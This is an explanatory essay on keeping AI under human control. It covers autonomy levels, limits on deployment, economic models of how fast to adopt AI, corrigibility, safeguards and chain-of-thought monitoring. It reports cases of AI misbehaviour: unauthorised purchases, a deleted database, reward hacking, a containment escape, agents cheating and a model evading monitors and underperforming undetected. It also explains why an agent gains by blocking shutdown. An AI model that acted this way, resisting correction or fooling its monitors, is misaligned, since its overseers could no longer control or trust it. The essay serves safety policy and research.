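| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | It works through the month's invoices until they are all paid |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes a program to pay a supplier that the existing software can't handle |

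Mitchell and colleagues would stop before the last level, at which a system writes and runs its own code. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A system that writes and runs its own code may create security holes that its developers didn't foresee, or override the controls on it. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research on agents against a list of values and concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy. They didn't compare how often systems at different levels cause harm, so their conclusion rests on reasoning rather than measurement. They also find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, though firms that now pay for coding agents might dispute that.

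Those coding agents are a problem for the proposal. They routinely write and run new code, so the table would put them at the top level. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, a coding agent on an isolated computer isn't fully autonomous, but the same agent might become so when somebody connects it to the bank's live systems. The ban would then have to cover how people set systems up as well as what developers build.

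### Aguirre's "Tool AI"

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but not very capable, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly capable but only at Go. Aguirre worries little about systems like these. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he thinks managing them will take a major effort. He would not build systems that fully combine all three. That rules out artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could replace people and not just assist them, and the superintelligence beyond it.

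He calls everything short of that point "Tool AI". He claims only that tools aren't inherently unsafe, and likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. Tools could also be combined into a general and capable system, provided that no single part comes close to AGI and people can understand how the parts work together.

Aguirre sets two requirements for keeping a powerful tool under meaningful human control. First, people must be "deeply and centrally involved" in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it. Second, to the extent that the system acts by itself, there must be a guarantee that limits what it can do. He uses "guarantee" to mean a stated probability of some event, with a reason to believe the figure. For instance, a firm might have to show that its agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance each year of paying an account that nobody approved. Engineers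 in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs about software will eventually provide them for AI, which would require progress in building controllable systems as well as limits on use.

Aguirre wrote in 2025 that most AI systems met the first requirement. That is harder to believe now, because some OpenAI researchers run sixteen agents at once. He also thought Tool AI was "probably manageable" if it stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time, but frontier models have since improved a great deal.

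It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent. Aguirre concedes in a note that pushing hard on one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A chatbot that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone writes a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step, carries out that step and feeds back the result. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate such a loop with a single line of code. Aguirre suggests training models that plan badly, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. But a customer can quickly turn a model sold as a tool into an agent, so a rule that binds only developers won't be enough.

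### Limits on a system's setting and powers

Stix and colleagues would limit each system where it works. Since people use "loss of control" for anything from an AI cheating on a test to human extinction, they began by sorting the outcomes. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They ended up with three degrees:

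- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. The upper boundary is about $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here, including long blackouts and an engineered pandemic.
- **Strict loss of control** is total and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them involve human extinction.

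Although deviation is on the list, Stix and colleagues don't regard it as loss of control in the strict sense. One of their examples of deviation is OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before making purchases.

The threshold suits governments better than firms, because an agent that emptied a small company's bank account could ruin the company and still count only as a deviation. The scheme is also less precise than it looks, because Stix and colleagues rank scenarios by severity and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt) but use the same cost estimate for both.

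The limits that Stix and colleagues propose don't depend on the dollar figures. They recommend restricting a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what the system is used for and where. For example, an AI that transcribes old documents for the military poses a different risk from one that helps choose targets. They treat critical infrastructure, many military uses and AI research as high-stakes, and they would not give AI direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits.

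Affordances are what a system's surroundings let it do, such as send email or run code. Permissions are what it is authorised to do with them, so an agent with access to a social media site may be allowed to read posts but not publish them. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only the affordances and permissions the task requires, which security engineers call "least privilege".

### An agent that pays a firm's bills

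Suppose a building-supplies wholesaler wants an agent to pay its 400 or so invoices a month. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent given access to a bank account to buy things could also drain the account. The wholesaler can't rule that out by studying the model, but it can limit how much of the account the agent can reach.

A firm deciding whether to use an AI agent should first consider where it will be deployed. Paying a wholesaler's suppliers isn't as high-stakes as running a power grid, though the same agent inside a bank's payment network might be. The wholesaler should still ask what else could fail if the agent did. If its warehouse software orders new stock whenever an invoice shows as paid, one mistaken payment could lead to a truckload of unwanted cement. The wholesaler could stop payments from triggering orders or have a person confirm large ones.

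Then it considers affordances. The agent needs to read invoices, purchase orders and delivery records, and to connect to the bank in some way. It doesn't need to browse the web or send email, so it gets neither. The bank connection is the dangerous part because, besides making payments, it may let whoever uses it add payees, change account details or raise the spending limit.

Permissions limit what the agent can do. The firm might let it pay only suppliers whose bank details an employee has entered, up to $2,000 per invoice and $20,000 per day. An employee must approve anything larger. If a fraudster sends a convincing invoice with a new account number, the agent can't pay it, even if it treats the invoice as genuine. And if an employee checks the payments every Friday, the firm can lose at most about $100,000 between checks. The firm can work out that figure without knowing how the model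 reasons.

The bank has to enforce these limits, and the agent must not be able to edit them. An agent may not follow an instruction to stay within $2,000. Operator made its purchase despite training that should have prevented it, and Stix and colleagues also mention a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being told not to change anything.

Even within these limits, the agent could pay the same $1,900 invoice twice, or pay for bricks that never arrived, and the firm would depend on the Friday check to find out. At the end of the month, a queue of larger invoices will build up, suppliers will complain, and someone will suggest raising the limit to $10,000. Stix and colleagues expect this kind of pressure, and warn that more advanced systems may also persuade users to grant them more powers. The clerk with the long queue is easy to persuade, so the firm should have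 somebody else decide whether to raise the limit.

Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will last. Restricting a system makes it less useful, and as AI improves, firms and states will have stronger reasons to loosen the restrictions, partly to keep up with rivals who already have. Future systems may also find ways around them. Stix and colleagues therefore expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a disaster if it malfunctions. After that, they think it very likely that something would eventually go wrong. They give no dates or probabilities, and their argument depends on there being enough time for a rare failure to happen. Their first recommendation is to avoid reaching that state.

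### What people give up by waiting

The most obvious objection to limits is that people would lose the benefits of AI, but Aguirre thinks they may lose "surprisingly little". Some of the most useful systems are narrow. By his account, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power decades of growth even if nobody trained anything bigger. Aguirre would give researchers better tools instead of replacing them. He admits that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

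He replies that if AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, people can still build it later, once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will benefit. If they rush and fail, there may be no second attempt. This argument is strong when the danger is permanent and the delay is temporary, but it is weaker for people who will die of a disease that AGI might have cured, because for them the delay is permanent. It also offers little support for ordinary limits on use, where extinction isn't at stake. A hospital that rejects triage software has to compare the software's mistakes with those its nurses make without it.

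Limits can also slow down learning. The wholesaler won't discover how an agent mishandles payments if it never lets one work on them, and Aguirre's plan to build AGI later depends on someone first learning how to make it safe. Economists have modelled this trade-off. The wholesaler can recover some of the lost learning by having the agent prepare payments for three months while the clerk keeps making them, then comparing the results. That would reveal many errors, though not how fraudsters behave once they know that software is paying the bills. The wholesaler could then let the agent pay small invoices from known suppliers, but that would teach it little about how the agent would handle a $50,000 invoice from a new one.

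## What economic models say about how fast to adopt AI

The wholesaler could wait to see how other firms fare with their payment agents instead of running its own trial. Economists have studied the same choice for whole economies, asking how quickly people should adopt AI when nobody yet knows whether it will do serious harm. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how people discover the harm and whether people can then stop using AI.

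### An example with two periods

A made-up example, simpler than any published model, shows how much depends on those two assumptions. Suppose a country is deciding whether to put AI tutors in all its schools. Using them everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each of two five-year periods, but there is a 10% chance that they damage children's ability to learn. If they do, they cause a loss of 12 in the second period wherever they are still in use. If schools use the tutors in the first period, everyone knows by the end of that period whether they are harmful.

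| Choice in period one | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere, can't reverse | 1 | 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wait, truth emerges anyway | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait, truth emerges only through use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try in 5% of schools, can't reverse | 0.05 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 × (1 − 12) = 0.845 | 0.895 |
| Adopt everywhere, can reverse | 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1.9 |

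If schools can't get rid of the tutors, adopting now brings a benefit of 1 in each of the two periods and a 10% chance of losing 12, for an expected value of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. Learning the truth later doesn't help, because nobody can act on it.

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit. If the country can learn whether the tutors are harmful without using them, perhaps from laboratory studies, schools adopt them in the 90% of cases where they are harmless, which is worth 0.9. If it can learn this only through use, it knows no more after five years than at the start. Adopting then would be worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it never adopts and gets nothing.

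A trial in 5% of schools brings a benefit of 0.05 in the first period. If the tutors prove harmless, every school adopts them and the country gets 1. If they prove harmful, the trial schools cannot drop them, and the country gets 5% of 1 − 12, or −0.55. With a 90% chance that the tutors are harmless and a 10% chance that they are harmful, the expected total is 0.05 + 0.9 − 0.055 = 0.895.

If schools can drop the tutors at no cost, adopting everywhere is best. The country gets 1 in the first period and keeps the tutors only if they are harmless, for a total of 1.9.

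The trial is worth almost as much as waiting if waiting would reveal the truth, and far more if it wouldn't. A country that doesn't know whether waiting would reveal the truth should therefore run the trial, provided that 5% of schools is enough to reveal the harm. If so small a trial had only a 5% chance of revealing it, five years without bad news would lower the probability of harm from 10% to only about 9.5%. That is too little to justify expanding, and the trial would be worth only 0.04.

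### When time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a "disaster", which could range from disinformation to mass unemployment. If it does, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even if the models harm learning.

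Society begins with a belief μ, the probability that there will be a disaster. If one is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives, so a λ of 0.05 a year means an average wait of 20 years. While nothing bad happens, people grow more confident:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The left side is the change in μ over time. The number of sectors using the technology doesn't appear in the equation, so society learns simply by waiting.

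A planner who wants the most output, after subtracting damage, should switch a sector to the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The remaining symbols are:

- Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and gₒ and gₙ are their yearly growth rates.
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector, which produces Qₒ with the old technology and αQₙ with the new one.
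- δ measures damage. After a disaster, a sector still using the new technology causes damage of δQₙ a year.
- η is the probability that the sector can't switch back.
- ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the planner values future output less. The model requires it to be higher than gₙ.

The left side of the inequality is what the sector gains from switching now. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the current risk of a disaster (μλ) multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back (η) and by everything a stuck sector would lose from then on. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly amount growing at rate g into a present value. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that δ is at least as large as α, so after a disaster the new technology does at least as much damage as it produces.

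Adoption should be gradual because μ falls as time passes without a disaster, while the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one. Sectors where little could go wrong should switch first. If α and η are the same everywhere, a sector should switch once its δ is below a threshold L:

L = α + (ρ − gₙ) × [(α − Qₒ/Qₙ)/(μλη) − (Qₒ/Qₙ)/(ρ − gₒ)]

In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% probability of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. They also assume that half the sectors that switch can't switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

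A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, damage grows with its capabilities, so faster growth makes it worse to be stuck with the technology. Second, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses little by comparison. In the formula, ρ − gₙ shrinks as growth speeds up, which lowers the threshold. The effect takes time to appear. With these numbers, the formula implies that about 3% of sectors use the new technology after 20 years at the slower growth rate and 5% at the faster one. After 30 years, the shares are 29% and 14%.

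The result depends on damage growing as capability grows. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show that if damage is a fixed amount, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The same is true in sectors where the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces. They argue that many feared harms of AI grow with its capabilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but software that misreads invoices should do less harm as it improves.

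The 40 and 60 years aren't forecasts either. In the illustration, the two technologies start out equally good, so switching gains nothing at first, and under the formula no sector adopts the new one for about 18 years at the slower growth rate. If the new technology started out 50% better, about 12% of sectors should adopt it immediately.

### Why one rule for all sectors isn't enough

Firms use the same inequality as the planner but count only the damage they will suffer themselves, which Acemoglu and Lensman call γ. Since γ is usually smaller than δ, firms adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the platforms might be among the first to adopt when they should be among the last.

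A government could tax every user of AI at the same rate. That would delay adoption, but firms with the least to lose would still go first. To correct the order with taxes, it would need a different one for each sector:

tax = μλη × (δ − γ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)

The tax is high where the public would suffer much more than the firm, or where the sector is likely to get stuck using AI. Setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damage AI might do in each sector, which governments don't have.

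Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a cruder rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where AI could do little damage may use it freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation, and combining it with a uniform tax works even better. The government would still need a rough idea of which sectors are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman see the EU's category of "high risk" uses as a similar approach.

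### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the idea that society learns just by waiting. He calls it "lab learning", because it treats AI as something a laboratory could prove safe before anyone used it. In his own model, people learn only through use. A planner chooses x, the share of full adoption in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out is also x. If no harm appears, the probability that AI is harmful falls from μ to

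μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

With full adoption, the planner learns for certain. With none, the probability stays at μ however long the planner waits.

If the planner can reverse adoption, adopting quickly can be worthwhile even for a pessimist. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period but also causes damage of 3 per period if AI is harmful, which has probability μ. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if μ is below one third. Now suppose the first period of adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner continues only if it is not. Ignoring discounting, full adoption is then worth 1 − 3μ in the first period and 1 − μ in the second. The total is 2 − 4μ, so adoption is worthwhile for μ up to one half.

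When adoption is irreversible, the effect of learning on first-period adoption depends on the planner's expectations. The table shows this effect relative to a planner who can't learn. An optimist here is a planner who expects the benefits to outweigh the damage even without learning more.

| How people learn | Adoption reversible | Adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
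| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that optimists should hold back if adoption can't be undone. They disagree most about pessimists, who may need to adopt a little AI to find out whether their pessimism is justified.

Both sides accept that people can learn about a technology's harms in more than one way. Acemoglu and Lensman say people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used, but they accept that people may also learn from early adoption. Gans accepts that testing before release works for drugs and buildings, but thinks it works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but have wider effects on behaviour once millions of people use it.

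The right speed for adopting AI therefore varies with the use. Testers can find many of a coding agent's security holes before a bank installs it, so the bank gains by waiting for the tests. But laboratory tests can't show what ten years with an AI tutor does to a child.

Gans also points out that governments can learn from adoption in other countries, so too little learning tends to take place. In the tutors example, a country whose neighbours try the tutors first can wait and get 0.9, but if every country waits, they all get nothing.

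In practice, he recommends a more cautious approach than full adoption. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he proposes small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. He also wants governments to fund alternative kinds of AI, because if the dominant kind turns out to be harmful, it may by then be too far ahead for people to switch easily.

### A trial, then release or withdrawal

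*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) focuses on small experiments and adds a problem that the other two models leave out. The company that builds an AI system may honestly believe it is safer than the regulator thinks, and the regulator can't see what the company believes.

They model one developer and two periods. The system should go to everyone immediately if

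u − I ≥ (N + χ)E

Here u is the system's value to a user, I is the harm the user expects to suffer from it, N is the number of households, and E is the expected harm to each household from each extra user. The term χ is 1 if the developer suffers that harm as a household does, and 0 if it doesn't. The developer's own test is u − I ≥ χE, which leaves out the harm to everybody else.

Suppose an AI system is worth $10 to each user, after subtracting any harm to that user, and each user costs each of a million households 0.002 cents. The total cost to households is $20 per user, which exceeds the $10 benefit, so the developer shouldn't release the system to everyone immediately. But the developer would do so because it bears almost none of that cost.

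In such cases, the regulator should limit the first release to a trial. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the system's effects, but it exposes more people to harm if the system is dangerous. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first users reveal the most and that trials have no fixed cost, so it is always worth trying the system on somebody. After the trial, the regulator either lets everyone use the system or has the developer withdraw it.

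Making developers pay for the harm they cause doesn't sufficiently deter a developer who thinks harm is unlikely, because that developer doesn't expect to have to pay. A tax in advance could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, and every developer would claim to be pessimistic to get a lower tax. A cap on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. The argument for a cap is even stronger if damages could exceed what the company can pay.

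Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy gives the best possible result, but they judge results by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too fearful, it will withdraw systems that would have done more good than harm.

When a release is irreversible, they treat the first decision as the only one, so their rule has the regulator either permit the release or forbid it. This fits an open-weight model well, because nobody can confine its release to 5% of users, but it doesn't fit the AI tutors, because a trial that commits a few schools to using them leaves the others free to refuse.

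Regulators already use trials like this in finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, though Anthropic set those limits itself.

A regulator may not know whether people will learn about a danger through use, through waiting or both. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo show in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) that a speed limit that adapts over time gives the best worst-case guarantee. The tutor trial has a similar advantage, since it gives up 0.005 if waiting would have worked and gains 0.895 if it wouldn't.

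*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models individual firms that expect better AI soon, and finds that a trial makes sense when it builds abilities that are still useful after the next model arrives. If the wholesaler's trial teaches its staff how fraudsters try to deceive an agent, that knowledge will probably still be useful after the agent is replaced. The trial has little advantage over waiting if staff learn only how to word instructions for this year's model.

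### What the models leave out

In all three models, a single planner or regulator makes the rules, and no rival refuses to wait. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* covers one country and says that cooperation between countries is essential when harms cross borders. If a competitor adopts AI anyway, a firm or country that waits may lose its market and still be exposed to the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models that kind of race for artificial general intelligence.

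The models also assume that a technology does no harm until somebody adopts it. But an AI system could do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it internally, and a cap on customers would not prevent that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* looks at the pace of development instead. In its model, safety research lowers the risk but needs the same computing power that developers use to make AI more capable, and nobody knows in advance how productive the research will be.

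Human control hardly appears in the models. They measure damage as lost output or welfare, and represent irreversibility only as a number or an assumption. Gans explicitly leaves out the danger that AI will concentrate power, and he doubts that governments would learn much about it from either trials or laboratory tests.

Finally, the models assume that AI behaves the same way in a trial as it does afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to exploit flaws in METR's tests are a reason to doubt this. Suppose a harmful AI tutor has a 50% chance of passing the 5% trial because it teaches well while inspectors are sampling its lessons. There is then a 5% chance that the tutors are harmful and the trial catches them, and a 5% chance that they are harmful and every school adopts them. The trial is worth 0.05 + 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.55 − 0.05 × 11, or about 0.37. That is less than the 0.895 a country would expect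 if it trusted the trial, and less than the 0.8 from adopting the tutors everywhere at the start. Running the trial for longer wouldn't help if the tutors taught well for as long as anyone was checking.

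## The case for building systems that stay controllable

A country that can't trust its trials of AI tutors would do better with tutors that behave the same whether or not anyone is checking, and that schools can switch off at any time. Some people who want humans to stay in control therefore put most of their effort into building such systems. They expect firms, schools and armies to use capable AI whatever anyone recommends, so they think control has to come from how engineers design a system and the safeguards they put around it.

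If engineers succeed in building AI systems that stay controllable, people can use them widely without losing control. Millions of people ride in lifts without knowing how they work, and all of them are protected by a brake that grips the rails if the car falls. Without that brake, few people would live on the thirtieth floor. OpenAI argues the same about AI, writing that safety "is what allows progress to go further". The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion may still be right.

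### Alignment training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to behave as they want. They may give it good answers to imitate, or pairs of answers marked to show which one people preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can also filter the text a model first learns from, to remove, say, instructions for making a chemical weapon. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists this filtering among current safeguards.

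Good alignment training means people have to step in less often. The wholesaler's spending limits would constrain a careless payment agent and a well-trained one equally, but the well-trained one would flag an invoice for bricks that never arrived.

Training rewards whatever the grader measures. If a coding agent earns points when its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can let a model score well while doing something its developers never wanted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it relies heavily on restricting what its models can reach.

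### Why a system might resist being switched off

Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, and a harmless goal doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent tries to pay as many invoices as possible, and by noon it has paid ten of the day's twenty. If the clerk switches it off, the total stays at ten, but if it blocks the switch and keeps running, it pays all twenty. Blocking the switch is the better plan for that goal, even if the agent has no fear of death or any other feeling. The same is true of most goals, because a system can't do much towards a goal once it is off.

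Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley suggested building systems that are unsure what people want. A person's decision to stop such a system gives it useful information. Suppose the agent's goal is to benefit the firm, and paying an invoice is worth 10 if the invoice is genuine and −20 if it is fake. The table shows what the agent can expect from each choice.

| How sure the agent is that the invoice is genuine | Pay without asking | Ask a clerk who is never wrong | Ask a clerk who is wrong a quarter of the time |
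|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.25 |

If an invoice has a 60% chance of being genuine, paying it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Asking a perfect clerk, who approves genuine invoices and stops fakes, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and even the fallible clerk is worth asking. At 90%, the agent should still ask the perfect clerk, but paying without asking is better than asking the fallible one.

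An agent like this has the least reason to accept correction when it is very confident and its overseer is often wrong. This may well be the situation when people oversee very capable systems. The calculation also assumes that the agent wants to benefit the firm, but alignment training may fail to instill that goal.

Another proposal is to give the agent a reward for being shut down equal to what it would have earned by continuing. The agent then has no reason to block its off switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any program it writes to help with its task.

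Today's language models don't maximise a single number, so this arithmetic describes them only loosely. It still suggests that making a system better at pursuing goals won't make it easier to stop, and that developers have to train and test for corrigibility separately.

### Interpretability and proof

An overseer who can judge a system only by its behaviour has little defence against one that behaves well only when watched. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts or tendencies, then alter a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In some chatbots, they have found a pattern that largely determines whether the chatbot refuses a request. Work like this could eventually let overseers notice when a system is deceiving them. But finding one pattern is far from understanding a whole model, and nobody can reliably read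 a frontier model's plans from its internal activity.

A mathematical proof would be stronger still. In formal verification, engineers state precisely what a program must never do and then prove that it never does it, whatever input it receives. The wholesaler's bank could prove that the small program relaying the agent's payments never relays one outside the firm's limits. The proof would cover even invoices that no tester would think of.

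The proof wouldn't show that the bricks arrived, or that the employee who approved a supplier entered the right account number. It also wouldn't cover payments that reach the bank by another route. Proving anything about the model itself is harder, because nobody can define "do no harm to suppliers" precisely enough. In a 2024 article, alignment researchers at Anthropic called it "probably infeasible" to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. Aguirre's hope for guarantees is therefore more realistic for the software around an AI model than for the model itself.

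### Engineering safeguards

Engineers have long built safe systems from parts they don't fully trust. Least privilege, which limits the payment agent to approved suppliers and small sums, is one of their methods. The wholesaler could add several others:

- A **fail-safe** puts the system in a safe state when something breaks. If the approved list fails to load, payments stop.
- A **circuit breaker** cuts the system off when its behaviour crosses a threshold. If the agent attempts five forbidden payments in an hour, it loses its bank connection until an employee restores it.
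- **Reversible actions** leave time to correct mistakes. If the bank holds each payment for a day and the clerk checks the list every morning, she can cancel a bad payment before the money leaves.

Circuit breakers help most where an agent acts faster than anyone can watch, and reversible actions give reviewers the time that the doctor with 24 charts lacked. But stopping an agent isn't always safe. A hospital that uses one to run its oxygen supply needs staff who can run the supply by hand. Safeguards can also fail. A kill switch at OpenAI failed when a model escaped its restricted training environment in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

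OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes (isolated environments) that restrict their privileges, places the sandboxes inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. It also looks for weaknesses by having its strongest models try to break out.

Layers like these help less if they share a weakness. Suppose there are three, and each misses one dangerous act in ten. If they fail independently, only one act in a thousand gets past all three. But if one act in twenty is undetectable to all three, at least one in twenty gets through, or 50 times as many. Shared weaknesses are a reason to be careful about using AI to supervise AI. OpenAI said in an August 2026 post that it expected models to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models. That would let safeguards keep up with faster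 systems, but models with similar training may miss the same dangerous acts.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

If AI improves faster than human researchers can align it, AI might do some of the alignment work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this for Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), using ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open-weight model. The agents read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results.

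Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 40% to 85% on an honesty test has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score (0.45/0.60). Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero.

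For all ten faults, the agents found methods that also worked on a test they hadn't seen, without significantly reducing the model's general abilities. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on every one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the people closed 20%. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. But the comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each automated result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't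 treat the result as a direct comparison. The difference in price may matter more in practice, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

In a test closer to how a developer might use the method, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

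Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but the monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so they may have missed tricks that the agents wouldn't recognise as cheating.

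The study is good evidence that AI can cheaply reduce faults that people have already identified and can measure. Chen and colleagues say this result may not extend to faults that nobody has a test for, or that appear only after days of work. They also didn't check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make agents more capable. Their code and tests are public, so outsiders can repeat the work on the open-weight models, but only Anthropic can repeat it on its unreleased version of Opus.

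### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

Frontier models write out much of their reasoning before they act. Developers have other models read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat. This monitoring gives developers some of the insight that interpretability research aims to provide, using far fewer resources, and it can alert them before any harm is done.

This safeguard got weaker in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The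 Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card calls the drop in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI also measured how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. According to the news site Forkast, the score rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. A higher score is bad for the people monitoring the model because the control belongs to the model, although Forkast describes the rise as an improvement in "controllability".

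OpenAI says Astra is nonetheless better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may behave better, but the monitors may also have missed more. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and they caught 40, the flags would halve even though misbehaviour fell by only a fifth. Both findings come from OpenAI, but the one about monitoring is more credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate how hard its product is to supervise.

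Forkast links the change to Astra's design, which lets the model do more of its processing internally before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

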